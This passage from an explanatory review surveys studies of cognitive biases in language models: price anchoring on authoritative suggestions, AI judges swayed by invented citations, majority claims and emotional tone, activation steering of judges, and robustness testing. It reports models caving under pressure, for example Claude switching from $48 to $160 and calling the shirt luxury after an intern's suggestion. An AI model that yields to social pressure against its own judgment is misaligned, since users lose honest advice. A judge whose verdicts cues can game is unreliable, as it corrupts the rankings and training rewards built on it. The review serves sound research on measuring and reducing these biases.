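| $78 / $70 | +5.17 | +8.46 | +11.41 | +11.07 |
| $100 / $90 | +2.79 | +8.45 | +12.94 | +21.28 |
| $160 | +4.91 | +5.18 | +12.11 | +10.88 |
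| $1,000 | −0.04 | +1.17 | +7.89 | +2.81 |

Some interaction between price and source is to be expected here. Suppose a model takes a weighted average of its own price, a, and the suggested price, s, and gives the suggestion a weight w that depends on the source. The price then moves by

w(s − a),

so the source matters more the further the suggestion is from the model's own price, even if w never changes. An interaction in dollars is therefore no sign that the two cues reinforce each other. The useful question is whether w stays the same.

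For Claude, the effects do not add up. When the suggested price was $52, Claude gave McKinsey's suggestion a weight of about 0.68 and the intern's about 0.23. At $100 the weights were 0.23 and 0.08, and at $160 both were about 0.05. Claude gave more weight to the better source when the price was plausible, and largely ignored both sources when it was not. A sensible adviser would do roughly the same, although the shift of about $5 towards an indefensible $160 is hard to justify.

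GPT was less regular. At $70 it moved most of the way to the suggested price regardless of the source, but at $47 it moved $7.60 when the suggestion came from McKinsey and only $0.66 when it came from the intern. The gap between McKinsey and the intern was wider at both $47 and $90 than at $58, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that the source affects GPT mainly when the suggestion matches its own price.

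When an intern suggested $58, GPT's average rose to about $63. Anchoring should not push the average past the suggested price, so mentioning the intern must have affected it in some other way. Claude's average hardly moved when the suggestion matched its own median, but its answers became more uniform. It recommended exactly $65 in 33.0% of runs without a suggestion and in 68.3% when McKinsey had suggested that price.

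Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tried Gemini 3 Flash and left it out of the main experiments. They describe its answers as unreliable, but they also say it showed little or no consistent response to the suggested price or the source. Because the two remaining models were selected in this way, the study can't show how common these effects are.

### The same suggestion after the first answer

In another part of the experiment, each model first recommended a price without any suggestion. The researchers then asked whether it was sure and said that somebody had suggested a different price. The table shows how often each model recommended exactly the suggested price, averaged over the seven sources.

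| Suggested price | Claude, suggestion first | Claude, after one challenge | GPT, suggestion first | GPT, after one challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $52 / $47 | 23.2% | 99.6% | 4.9% | 25.9% |
| $78 / $70 | 14.8% | 97.5% | 7.0% | 32.1% |
| $100 / $90 | 0.1% | 63.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| $160 | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Claude accepted a suggested price far more readily after it had given its own. In one conversation it priced the shirt at $48, then switched to $160 and described the shirt as a luxury product after being told that an intern had suggested $160. After up to four further messages repeated the suggestion more insistently, Claude had accepted $160 in 83.4% of conversations. It accepted $10, which is less than the shirt cost to make, in 13.0%. GPT never accepted either price.

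Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a challenge moves both models more than an early suggestion does. For GPT, this depends on the measure. When the suggestion of $70 came first, GPT seldom matched it exactly, but 85.2% of its prices were within $2 of it. When the suggestion came afterwards, only about 69% of conversations ended within $2 of it, even after up to five challenges. With a suggestion of $47, the result was the opposite, with 49.1% within $2 when the suggestion came first and about 72% after the challenges.

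They also say that the source made little difference to Claude once they had challenged its answer, but it did make a difference when the price was $100. Claude accepted that price in 43.2% of conversations when it came from an intern, 79.3% when it came from McKinsey and 89.6% when it came from an unnamed "previous analysis". At $52, between 99.0% and 100% of conversations ended in agreement after one challenge, whoever the source was, which left almost no room for a difference. Authority and pressure were therefore still working together, but agreement at the plausible prices was too high to show it.

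Timing may not be the only cause of the difference, because the wording also changed. The later message expressed doubt about the model's answer and introduced the suggestion with "in fact", while the earlier one only asked the model to note the suggestion. Every challenge included a price and a source, so the experiment did not test how Claude would respond if the user only asked whether it was sure.

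### A biased message before a biased question

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, found that people also showed stronger framing and status quo effects in some tasks after a demanding exchange with a chatbot. Weerasekara and colleagues ran the widest crossed experiment on language models. They combined nine biases that a user's message might show with nine that a question might provoke in the model, giving 81 pairs.

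Each pair is a small crossed experiment, because the question and the message before it can each be neutral or biased. The score compares the answers to the neutral and biased versions of the question, so the two cues interact if the score changes when a biased message replaces the neutral one.

| Model | Score, no message | Neutral message | Biased message | Effect of biased content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
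| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 | +0.037 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 | −0.007 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 | −0.018 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 | −0.020 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 | −0.028 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 | −0.039 |

A biased message raised the score in six of the eight models compared with no message, but a neutral message raised it more in five of those six. Compared with the neutral message, the biased message clearly lowered the score in five models and clearly raised it only in Claude. The differences for DeepSeek and Qwen could be due to chance. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that openly biased reasoning makes a model more cautious.

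The differences could also come from more or less erratic answers, because the averages ignore the direction of each shift. Suppose a model has no bias overall, and its scores scatter around zero in a bell-shaped curve with standard deviation σ. The average size of the scores is then

σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ.

With a standard deviation of 0.44, this unbiased model would score 0.35. If a neutral message made its answers more erratic and raised the standard deviation to 0.55, it would score 0.44. These are almost exactly the figures for Llama 3.1 8B. Similarly, a biased message might lower the score just by making the answers steadier.

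The models always chose their most probable answer, which removes most of the variation between repeated runs but not erratic differences between scenarios. Averages that kept the sign would show whether the shifts had a consistent direction. The paper's appendix describes another score, with 0 for an unbiased choice, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 1 for a biased one. Ignoring the sign would make no difference on that scale, but a model that chose the three equally often would still average 0.5.

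The user's bias did not make the model especially prone to the same bias. For Llama 3.1 8B, biased content lowered the score by 0.020 when the two biases matched and by 0.026 when they differed, a gap well within the margin of error. Matching biases did not have a larger effect on the other models either. The effect depended more on which bias the question tested. Biased messages tended to increase the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take), whichever bias the user showed. They had almost no effect on anchoring or confirmation bias.

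In one of the 81 pairs, a user shows confirmation bias before a question that tests framing. None of these experiments comes closer to combining two of the three main biases. The paper shows individual pairs only as colours on a heat map, so it gives no number for this interaction. Authority is not among the nine biases.

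## Do the same biases distort models that grade other answers?

Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model do it. This judge model either scores each answer, for example from 1 to 10, or reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Benchmarks such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval use these judgements to rank models. Developers also use them in training, rewarding a model more for answers the judge rates highly.

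Suppose a judge compares two explanations of a drug's side effects and gives the first a 55% chance of being better. If adding a reference to the second explanation raises its log-odds by 0.5, the first falls to 43% and the judge picks the second. If the first had started at 90%, the same reference would have lowered it only to 85%, and the judge would still have picked it.

Close comparisons like this can decide a ranking. Suppose system X beats system Y in 520 of 1,000 comparisons. If Y starts adding references and wins 50 comparisons that it would otherwise have lost, it moves ahead with 530 wins, although its explanations are no better. In training, if the reward is the judge's score or probability, any increase from a reference teaches the model to add more references, real or fake, even when the verdict stays the same.

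### A catalogue of twelve biases

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a set of automatic tests for twelve judge biases. Five concern the answer's position, length, emotional tone, citations and reasoning flaws. Four concern remarks about an answer, which can name a famous model as its author, give the author's social identity, claim that most people prefer the answer, or mention something irrelevant such as a love of pasta. The other three are a judge's preference for its own answers, its response to an answer's revision history, and the effect of reasoning before judging. CALM has no test for confirmation bias or for gain and loss wording.

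For the authority test, GPT-4-Turbo read an answer and invented a plausible book as its source, with an author, a title, a year between 1990 and 2024 and a page number. Other versions used an invented web address or a quotation from a famous person. The rest of the answer stayed the same.

The six judges changed between 14% and 34% of their verdicts after a citation appeared, and between 21% and 39% after a claim about majority opinion. But they also changed 8% to 14% when Ye and colleagues repeated the prompt unchanged. GPT-4-Turbo changed 15.4% with a citation and 14.4% without one, so its citation result was almost entirely noise. ChatGPT changed 33.8% with a citation and 9.4% without one.

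Ye and colleagues report that judges openly favoured answers with fake citations, but their percentages count changes in either direction. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that most citations in the published data file belonged to other answers, apparently because of a mix-up.

### Citations now count against an answer

Lukassen and colleagues generated new citations with CALM's instructions and added them to the better and the worse answer in turn. They tested seven judge models, two from 2024 and five from 2026, on 150 pairs of answers. They also tested how the judges responded to claims that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. The last column of the table shows how many verdicts these claims changed, after subtracting the noise floor.

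| Judge | Accuracy, no citation | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer | Verdicts changed by majority claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% | 15 points |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% | 3 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% | 1 point |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% | 6 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% | 3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% | 5 points |
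| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% | 6 points |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with citations. The other models were less likely to choose an answer if it had a citation, so their accuracy rose when the citation was on the worse answer and fell when it was on the better one. A test that put citations only on worse answers would have made GPT-6.1 Sol look like an excellent judge.

Judges may be right to penalise an invented citation, such as one that credited Nelson Mandela with the answer to a question about how young birds grow up. But invented books, which are harder to recognise as fakes, reversed about as many of the 2026 models' verdicts as invented quotations did (roughly 40% when the citation was on the better answer). The judges may penalise any source they cannot check. This possibility also makes the AuthorityBench results harder to interpret. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge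 that only a test with real citations could settle this.

Majority claims had little effect on the 2026 judge models. They had more effect on several typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text, as Jev does. Across eight such models, the claims changed verdicts by 3 to 27 points. The changes were 26 points for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef, but only 6 for Qwen3.8-27B, the model both are built on. The cause is unclear because the two models differed from Qwen in their training, in the format of the request and in not writing an explanation before giving a verdict. The difference could matter in practice because a typical 2026 judge model costs 37 times as much to run as a typed decision model.

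The probabilities from these models confirm that close comparisons are the most vulnerable. In most of the tests, cues reversed 30% of verdicts that a model had given with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those it had given with more than 90%. The exceptions were citations and emotional language on the better answer, which also reversed many confident verdicts.

Emotional language had the largest effect. CALM used GPT-4-Turbo to rewrite the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and with these rewrites the typical 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%. This test is the closest to framing, but it doesn't change only the wording. The original answers differed mainly in clarity and coherence, and an angry rewrite full of exclamations may really be less clear.

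### Judges that reason first

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a test for judges, from 79% to 90%. It also made the model's verdicts more stable. A claim that 90% of people preferred one answer changed 13.4% of verdicts without reasoning and 8.2% with it.

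Most of this improvement had little to do with majority opinion. An irrelevant sentence about an assistant's volunteer work at an animal shelter changed 10.8% of verdicts without reasoning and 6.2% with it. The majority claim changed only 2.6 points more than that without reasoning and 2.0 points more with it. The comparison is imperfect because the shelter sentence also praised the assistant and called him popular.

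The study did not test citations. The closest test labelled the author of an answer as "Human Expert", "ChatGPT" or "Qwen3". These labels changed 8.8% of verdicts without reasoning and 6.8% with it, but the paper combines the results for all three labels, so the effect of the expert label alone is unknown.

### Inside the judge

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of bias in the internal activity of three open models as they scored answers from 1 to 10. The study used seven kinds of cue, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, on answers to 4,500 questions.

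The unfavourable versions had much larger effects. With Llama 3.1 8B as the grader, a note saying that most reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.6 points on average. A note saying that most had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about half a point. Adding an academic-style citation made almost no difference on average.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Xu and colleagues recorded these numbers at the end of the prompt, with and without a cue, and looked at cases where the cue had clearly changed the score. From the differences they estimated a direction for each kind of cue, meaning a characteristic pattern of increases and decreases in the numbers. They then changed the activity of one layer directly:

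h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original list, v is the direction and α sets the size and sign of the change.

Adding the direction for an unfavourable cue to the judge's activity lowered the scores of answers that had no cue. Subtracting it when the judge graded answers with the cue brought their scores back close to normal. A random direction of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect. These directions can therefore control the score, though Xu and colleagues note that the cues may also affect it in other ways.

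Replacing the direction for one cue with that for another, at the same layer and strength, tested whether different biases share a direction. The correct direction had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of the substitute, which had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random direction. The directions therefore seem to overlap only partly.

This overlap does not mean that two cues reinforce each other. Suppose the score depends on a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w. If two cues change h by d₁ and d₂, together they change the sum by

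w·(d₁ + d₂) = w·d₁ + w·d₂.

The effects add up whether the two directions are identical or completely different. The cues would interact if one altered the change caused by the other, or if the final score depended nonlinearly on the sum. Xu and colleagues' main experiments used one cue and one direction at a time, so they do not show whether the effects add or interact.

The overlap may also have little to do with bias. The researchers estimated the directions for unfavourable cues from cases in which the score had dropped, so the shared part could represent a low score for any reason. Comparing the shared part with the direction for genuinely bad answers would test this.

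Xu and colleagues also used the directions to predict which answers with unfavourable cues would lose at least one point, on three benchmarks they had not used to estimate the directions. Given one answer that lost points and one that did not, the predictor ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text.

### When one remedy affects another bias

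If a judge's biases overlap, a remedy for one could weaken or worsen others. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested nine remedies on five models and measured their effects on preferences for an answer's position, length, formatting and source model family. It did not measure bias towards authority or majority opinion.

For the formatting test, Soumik wrote the same content with and without Markdown features such as headings and bullet points. The bias score was the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one, so a judge that always called a tie would score zero. GPT-4o scored 0.10, and the other four models scored between 0.40 and 0.76. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

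Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Sonnet 4's formatting score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Another remedy combined reasoning with a list of criteria and ran every comparison in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's formatting score also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, which could be chance. The higher agreement clearly did not come from reducing Claude's formatting bias, which was its largest.

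An earlier version of the analysis found that running comparisons in both orders had larger and more consistent side effects. That version identified the longer answer by its position in the prompt, although the longer answer came first in 34 pairs and second in 16. Its measure of length bias therefore included any preference for a position. After the correction, running comparisons in both orders changed the length scores by at most 0.16 and the formatting scores by at most 0.06, with no consistent direction. The paper's main claims still include that all five models preferred shorter answers, but in the corrected figures three preferred longer ones.

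Running comparisons in both orders did more harm on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. The procedure declared a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed, and a tie was always wrong on these questions. Accuracy fell in all five models, by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

### Panels and debates

Voting can cancel errors if the judges make them on different cases. Suppose three judges all prefer the better answer, and a cue makes each of them switch 20% of the time. If they switch independently, the majority will be wrong in 10.4% of cases. If they all switch on the same cases, it will be wrong in 20%, the same as a single judge.

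Lukassen and colleagues measured how often two judges changed their verdicts on the same prompt, but they did not test panels. The table shows the averages for pairs of 2026 judge models.

| Cue | Second judge changes if the first does | Second judge changes if the first doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | 81% | 10% |
| Citation on better answer | 60% | 23% |
| Majority claim | 16% | 9% |

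Voting would therefore do little against emotional language or invented citations, but could remove more of the verdict changes that follow a majority claim. Adding a typed decision model would not make the panel much more diverse, because these models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts as the judge models. Some of this overlap may be justified, because every good judge should change its verdict if a rewrite makes an answer worse.

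*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a different kind of panel, in which a final judge read the verdicts of several others and either chose one or wrote its own. With four models in the panel, a majority claim left 64% to 75% of the final verdicts unchanged on CALM's data, compared with 69% to 77% for the same judges working alone. All the verdicts the final judge read came from models that had seen the same claim.

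The panels did better when the two answers swapped places. On the same data, GPT-4o mini kept 79.3% of its verdicts after the swap when it judged alone, and 85.4% when it read four other verdicts before writing a final one.

Ma and colleagues also set up debates in which one model judged the answers, a second criticised its verdict, and the first could then revise it. They conclude that debate amplifies bias. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, the share of verdicts that a majority claim did not change fell from 68.8% to 64.5% after one round and was 64.2% after three.

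However, the debate may simply have made the verdicts more erratic. The researchers had encouraged the critic to disagree, and they did not test for this effect by repeating the debates without any cue. DeepSeek-V3's consistency fell further in two other tests, by 14 points when the answers swapped places and by 13 when the prompt told the judge to solve the problem first. A general loss of stability would explain all three drops, even if the debate did not make the majority claim more persuasive.

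The choice of critic made a large difference to the judge's consistency. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o mini kept 79.3% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. This fell to 64.8% after three rounds with a copy of itself as critic, but rose to 83.1% with a critic modified to ignore the order of the answers. Because that critic's output is the same in both orders, it pushes the judge towards the same verdict each time, whether or not that verdict is right.

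## What do these findings mean for testing a model and relying on its judgement?

Anyone who wants a model's help with hiring, lending or medical triage needs to know how often an irrelevant detail would change its decision. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty measured this with ICE-Guard, a collection of paired cases from ten fields. They asked eleven models for a decision and a brief reason for both versions of each case.

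Authority swaps changed the source's credentials, for example by attributing the same "strong buy" rating to JP Morgan's top analyst or a retail investor's blog. Framing swaps reworded a fact, for example from "95% of patients survive" to "5% die". Demographic swaps changed a name or another sign of identity. The table shows how often the decision flipped across all the models.

| Field | Demographic | Authority | Framing |
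|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Content moderation | 4.7% | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Insurance | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Criminal justice | 3.7% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Healthcare | 0.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Lending | 0.0% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Legal | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Education | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Customer service | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Mean | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

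Basu and Chakraborty conclude that authority and framing affect decisions more than demographic details do, and that researchers have focused too much on demographics. But finance accounts for much of the difference. Without it, the means for authority and framing fall to 3.9% and 3.3%.

A bigger problem is that the overall rate of changed decisions is below the noise floor. Basu and Chakraborty put that floor at about 5%, the rate at which decisions changed across 300 pairs that differed only in punctuation or a synonym. The models changed their decisions in 140 of about 3,260 test pairs, or 4.3%. Of the 30 results in the table, only authority in finance, framing in finance and authority in hiring have confidence intervals wholly above 5%.

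A floor of 5% cannot be right for every field, though. Five of the results are zero, each from about 110 pairs, and if the true floor were 5%, each would have had less than a 1% chance of being zero. A separate floor for each field and model would have made the small effects easier to interpret.

Each model saw only ten pairs for each kind of swap in each field, so a single flip changes its rate by ten percentage points. The study cannot show which models are unreliable in finance. If all eleven models saw the same ten pairs, a few unusual scenarios could account for much of the 22.6%. Some of those flips may also have been reasonable, because a professional analyst's rating is probably better evidence than a blogger's.

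Basu and Chakraborty offer another argument that the flips were not noise. They used a smaller language model to compare the reasons given for the two decisions, and in 80% of flips the reasons did not imply each other. But a model that flips at random will usually give a different reason too, because it has a different decision to explain. Making the same comparison for flips in the control pairs would show whether 80% is unusual.

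They also wrote 300 criminal cases from the records of real American defendants. On these, GPT-5.2 changed 14% of its decisions after authority swaps and 16% after framing swaps, far above the eleven models' combined rates on invented criminal cases. These percentages are based on only seven and eight flips, and the paper does not give GPT-5.2's own rates on the invented criminal cases. Even so, a low flip rate on invented cases is only weak evidence that a model will rarely flip on real ones.

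### Letting fixed rules decide

Basu and Chakraborty propose taking the decision away from the model. The model only fills in a form with facts from the case, and a short program applies fixed rules to the form. For a loan, good credit earns two points, and stable employment and low debt relative to income earn one each. The program approves any application with at least two points. The form has no space for an expert's prestige or a flattering description, so these can affect the decision only by changing how the model fills in the form.

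Flip rates fell in seven of the nine models tested this way. Kimi K2.5 went from 5.5% to zero and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 5.3% to 0.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at 1.3%, while GPT-5.2 rose from 3.7% to 6.2%.

Basu and Chakraborty think GPT-5.2 probably extracted the facts inconsistently. Under fixed rules, a small inconsistency can change the decision. For example, an applicant with fair credit, a stable job and low debt has exactly two points. If the model records the debt as "low" in one version and "medium" in the other, the decision flips, whereas a model that weighed the whole case might have approved both. The increase could also be partly chance, since GPT-5.2's original rate comes from only 11 flips in 300 pairs.

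The results for university admissions fit the idea that rules can magnify small differences. When the models decided freely, authority swaps changed 0.9% of admission decisions and framing swaps changed none. With the form, the rates rose to 12.2% and 16.3%. Most of this bias appeared only with the form, although the paper describes it as residual. One item on the admissions form, how well the applicant fits the programme, is itself a judgement. In hiring, the form reduced all three flip rates to zero, and in finance it roughly halved the rates for authority and framing.

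Consistent decisions are not necessarily good ones. A program that approved every loan would never change its decision. The loan rule above approves anybody with good credit, even if they have heavy debts and no steady job, and Basu and Chakraborty did not measure whether the decisions were right. Their remedy best suits an organisation that already has written criteria it can defend.

### What single-cue tests leave open

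ICE-Guard tests each swap separately, so it cannot show what happens when a prestigious source also uses slanted wording. Predicting that from the separate results requires an assumption about how the cues combine.

Suppose a hospital will accept a model that gets no more than 10% of diagnoses wrong. The model gets 2% wrong with plain prompts, 5% when a specialist suggests a wrong diagnosis, 6% when the patient does and 4% with misleading wording. It passes every test, but the error rate we would predict with all three cues together depends on how we assume their effects combine.

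| Assumption | Error rate with all three cues |
|---|---|
| Only the strongest cue matters | 6% |
| Effects add in percentage points | 11% |
| Every case that fails also fails with one cue alone | At most 15% |
| Effects add in log-odds | 25% |
| None | Anything from 0% to 100% |

If the joint effect is super-additive in percentage points, the hospital will underestimate the risk even if it adds up the results of the single-cue tests. If the effect is sub-additive, adding them up will overstate the risk, and the hospital might reject a model because of a predicted error rate of 11% when the true rate never exceeds 6%.

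In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) found a large gap of this kind in models that answer questions about photographs. They made 20 changes to each image, such as blurring it, and 20 to the text of each question, such as adding typing errors. They tested all 400 combinations. Qwen2.5-VL passed every test with one change on 540 questions, but it failed at least one combination on 29% of them. For Qwen3-VL, the figure was 26% of 658 questions. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred or only the question was slightly garbled, but answered "brown" when both were.

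Random variation explains little of this. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of a matched set of passed tests failed when repeated. But blur and typing errors are not cognitive cues, so these percentages don't measure how often expert opinions and slanted wording would together mislead a model. They also don't show that one change amplifies another, because two small shifts in log-odds can add up to a changed answer without interacting.

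Testers can reduce the number of model runs by testing single changes and pairs, then using the results to predict the effects of larger combinations. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) did this for four image tasks and one language task. Its predictions for three or four changes had an overall error of less than 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer model runs. A good overall estimate can still miss one very harmful combination, so testers should run the most important combinations directly.

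They also describe multiplying the accuracies as a shortcut for changes that act independently. Unlike the earlier calculation for independent causes of error, this shortcut ignores the baseline, so it predicts too low an accuracy if the model gets some unaltered cases wrong.

### Choosing which combinations to test

The 30 biases that Malberg and colleagues tested form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and more than a billion combinations in all, which is too many to test them all. Software testers have the same problem with programs that have many settings. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that one or two settings cause most software failures, and that nearly all involve no more than six.

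Testers can catch many faults by using pairwise coverage, in which a small set of tests includes every combination of values for every pair of settings. Four prompts are enough for three cues: one with no cues, and three with a different pair of cues each. For any two cues, one prompt then has both, one has only the first, one has only the second, and one has neither.

Eight prompts are enough to test 30 cues so that, for every pair, some prompt contains both cues, some contain each without the other, and some contain neither. The tester puts every cue in prompt 1 and in three of the other seven prompts. There are 35 ways to choose three prompts from seven, so each cue can have a different set. Any two cues then appear together in prompt 1, and each appears somewhere without the other because their sets differ. The two cues take up at most seven prompts, so at least one prompt contains neither.

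But prompt 1 contains all 30 cues and the others contain about 13 each, far more than people put in real prompts. If the model fails, the tester won't know which cues were responsible, and cues that favour different answers may cancel out and hide a problem. Putting two cues in the same prompt also doesn't measure their interaction, which requires a crossed experiment with four conditions (neither cue, each cue alone, and both together).

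In the experiment by Wan and Wang, too, other methods found more failures than pairwise coverage. With 25 combinations per question, pairwise coverage found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions for the two Qwen models. Trying the strongest changes first found 65% to 68%, and trying the combinations that had most often misled other models found about 80%. Someone testing for cognitive biases could also start with strong cues and with combinations that have misled earlier models.

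The combinations tested should also be ones that occur in real use. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) searched for combinations that sharply reduced accuracy but left the input similar to the original. But similarity is only a rough guide to how common a combination is. An organisation with records of real prompts can count how often cues occur together.

For example, a health chatbot probably receives many messages in which a worried user names a diagnosis, mentions a doctor's opinion and describes mainly the symptoms that fit. Crossing those three cues in an experiment would be more useful than crossing three chosen at random. The experiment should also include earlier messages in the conversation, since Weerasekara and colleagues found that even a neutral earlier message changed the measured bias in all eight models they tested.

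### Average and worst-case robustness

If a combination c makes up a share w of real prompts and has an error rate e, the average error rate is

Σ w(c) × e(c),

while the worst-case rate is the largest e(c). The two can be very different. On the questions that passed every single-change test, Qwen2.5-VL failed only 0.5% of the combined tests in the experiment by Wan and Wang, yet 29% of those questions had at least one combination that produced a wrong answer.

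The average is a reasonable guide when nobody is trying to influence the result through the prompt. The worst case matters more when somebody can choose the prompt, as when a loan applicant keeps rewording an application until the model approves it.

How much a change to a question lowers accuracy depends on the kind of change. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice tests without changing their meaning. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most harmful change to individual words, such as adding typing errors, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. Pairs of changes lowered the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, by up to about 45%, far more than single changes did, and their order affected the result.

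A single change also altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of comparisons. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that the type of change affected results for every combination of model and question set. A buyer should therefore test a model on the decisions it will make, because a general robustness score may rank the candidates wrongly.

### Consistency and accuracy

A model can be consistent and wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency by repeating each task and averaging (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, as does one that succeeds 10% of the time, and a model that always fails scores a perfect 1.

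Inconsistency sets a minimum on the number of errors. If two versions of a case deserve the same answer, a model that answers them differently must be wrong at least once. A flip rate of f therefore means at least f/2 of the answers are wrong.

In ICE-Guard's finance cases, the recommendation flipped between the two wordings 20.4% of the time. If the wordings were equivalent, at least one recommendation in each flipped pair was wrong, so at least 10% of all the recommendations were wrong, whether framing or noise caused the flips. This reasoning does not apply to authority swaps, because a better source can justify a different decision.

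### One instruction, opposite effects

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a seemingly easy safeguard by telling GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to think carefully, rely on objective facts and evaluate all the options fairly. The test covered the 30 biases from the collection by Malberg and colleagues. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the same case without the biasing detail.

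| Bias | No instruction | With instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | 16.5% | 24.2% | +7.7 points |
| Framing | 17.7% | 24.3% | +6.6 points |
| Halo effect (one good quality colours the rest) | 57.9% | 44.6% | −13.4 points |
| Mental accounting (treating money differently by its source or purpose) | 33.4% | 16.8% | −16.6 points |
| Disposition effect (selling winners and keeping losers) | 82.4% | 62.8% | −19.6 points |
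| Hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing immediate rewards) | 42.8% | 21.8% | −21.0 points |

Across all 30 biases, accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction interfered with useful rules of thumb in financial decisions. The gains for illusion of control and framing were among the largest of the 30, so chance may have inflated them, but the biggest losses are too large to be due to chance.

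However, the measure may exaggerate the harm. The instruction could have changed a model's answers with or without the biasing detail, and the paper does not make clear whether the comparison answers came from prompts that included the instruction. If they did not, that change would count as lower accuracy even if the detail had no more influence than before.

Huang and colleagues report a much larger improvement, of 40.5 points, in models' tendency to choose the first option in survey questions. Their instruction was a note that the options were in random order. But they also shuffled the options, which would spread a model's favourite answer across different positions even if the note had no effect.

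They also tried changing the models' internal activity directly, which reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Changes in random directions worked almost as well, so the benefit may have come largely from general disruption. The version aimed at biases in judgement also lowered Qwen's scores on unrelated tests by 19 points on average, although Llama's hardly changed.

A tester should therefore repeat the whole test after adding any remedy, including an instruction, prompt rewriting, restated probabilities or a panel of judges. The new test should include prompts without cues and prompts in which the expert is right. Otherwise the tester could miss that a remedy reduces one bias but makes the model worse at ordinary cases or more likely to ignore good advice.

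### What to publish

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance in early 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". For a test of two cues, a useful report could be short. With the invented figures used earlier for a specialist's opinion and a user's belief, it might read as follows:

"We tested 500 different cases in each condition. The error rate was 5% with no cue, 15% with the specialist's wrong diagnosis, 20% with the user's wrong belief and 38% with both. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects by 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 15). In log-odds, the interaction was −0.31 (−0.86 to 0.24). Repeating the prompt without cues changed 4% of the answers."

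A seller who names the scale can't call the same result "reinforcement" or "no reinforcement" depending on which suits them. The four error rates let readers check the claim on another scale.

Testers need to measure the noise floor separately for each model and type of case. Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question once, and they acknowledge that their estimate of the effect of prompt changes on a model's results may therefore include random variation. Testers should also publish the prompts, state which answer each cue favours, and report the number of different cases separately from the number of repeated answers.

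A good analysis has to allow for some questions being harder than others. NIST's report AI 800-3 uses generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with a language model's overall accuracy. It applied them to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that the mixed models measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. Testers who use mixed models to estimate the effects of cues should still publish the four raw error rates, because these models often give effects in log-odds.

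### When to check a model's answer

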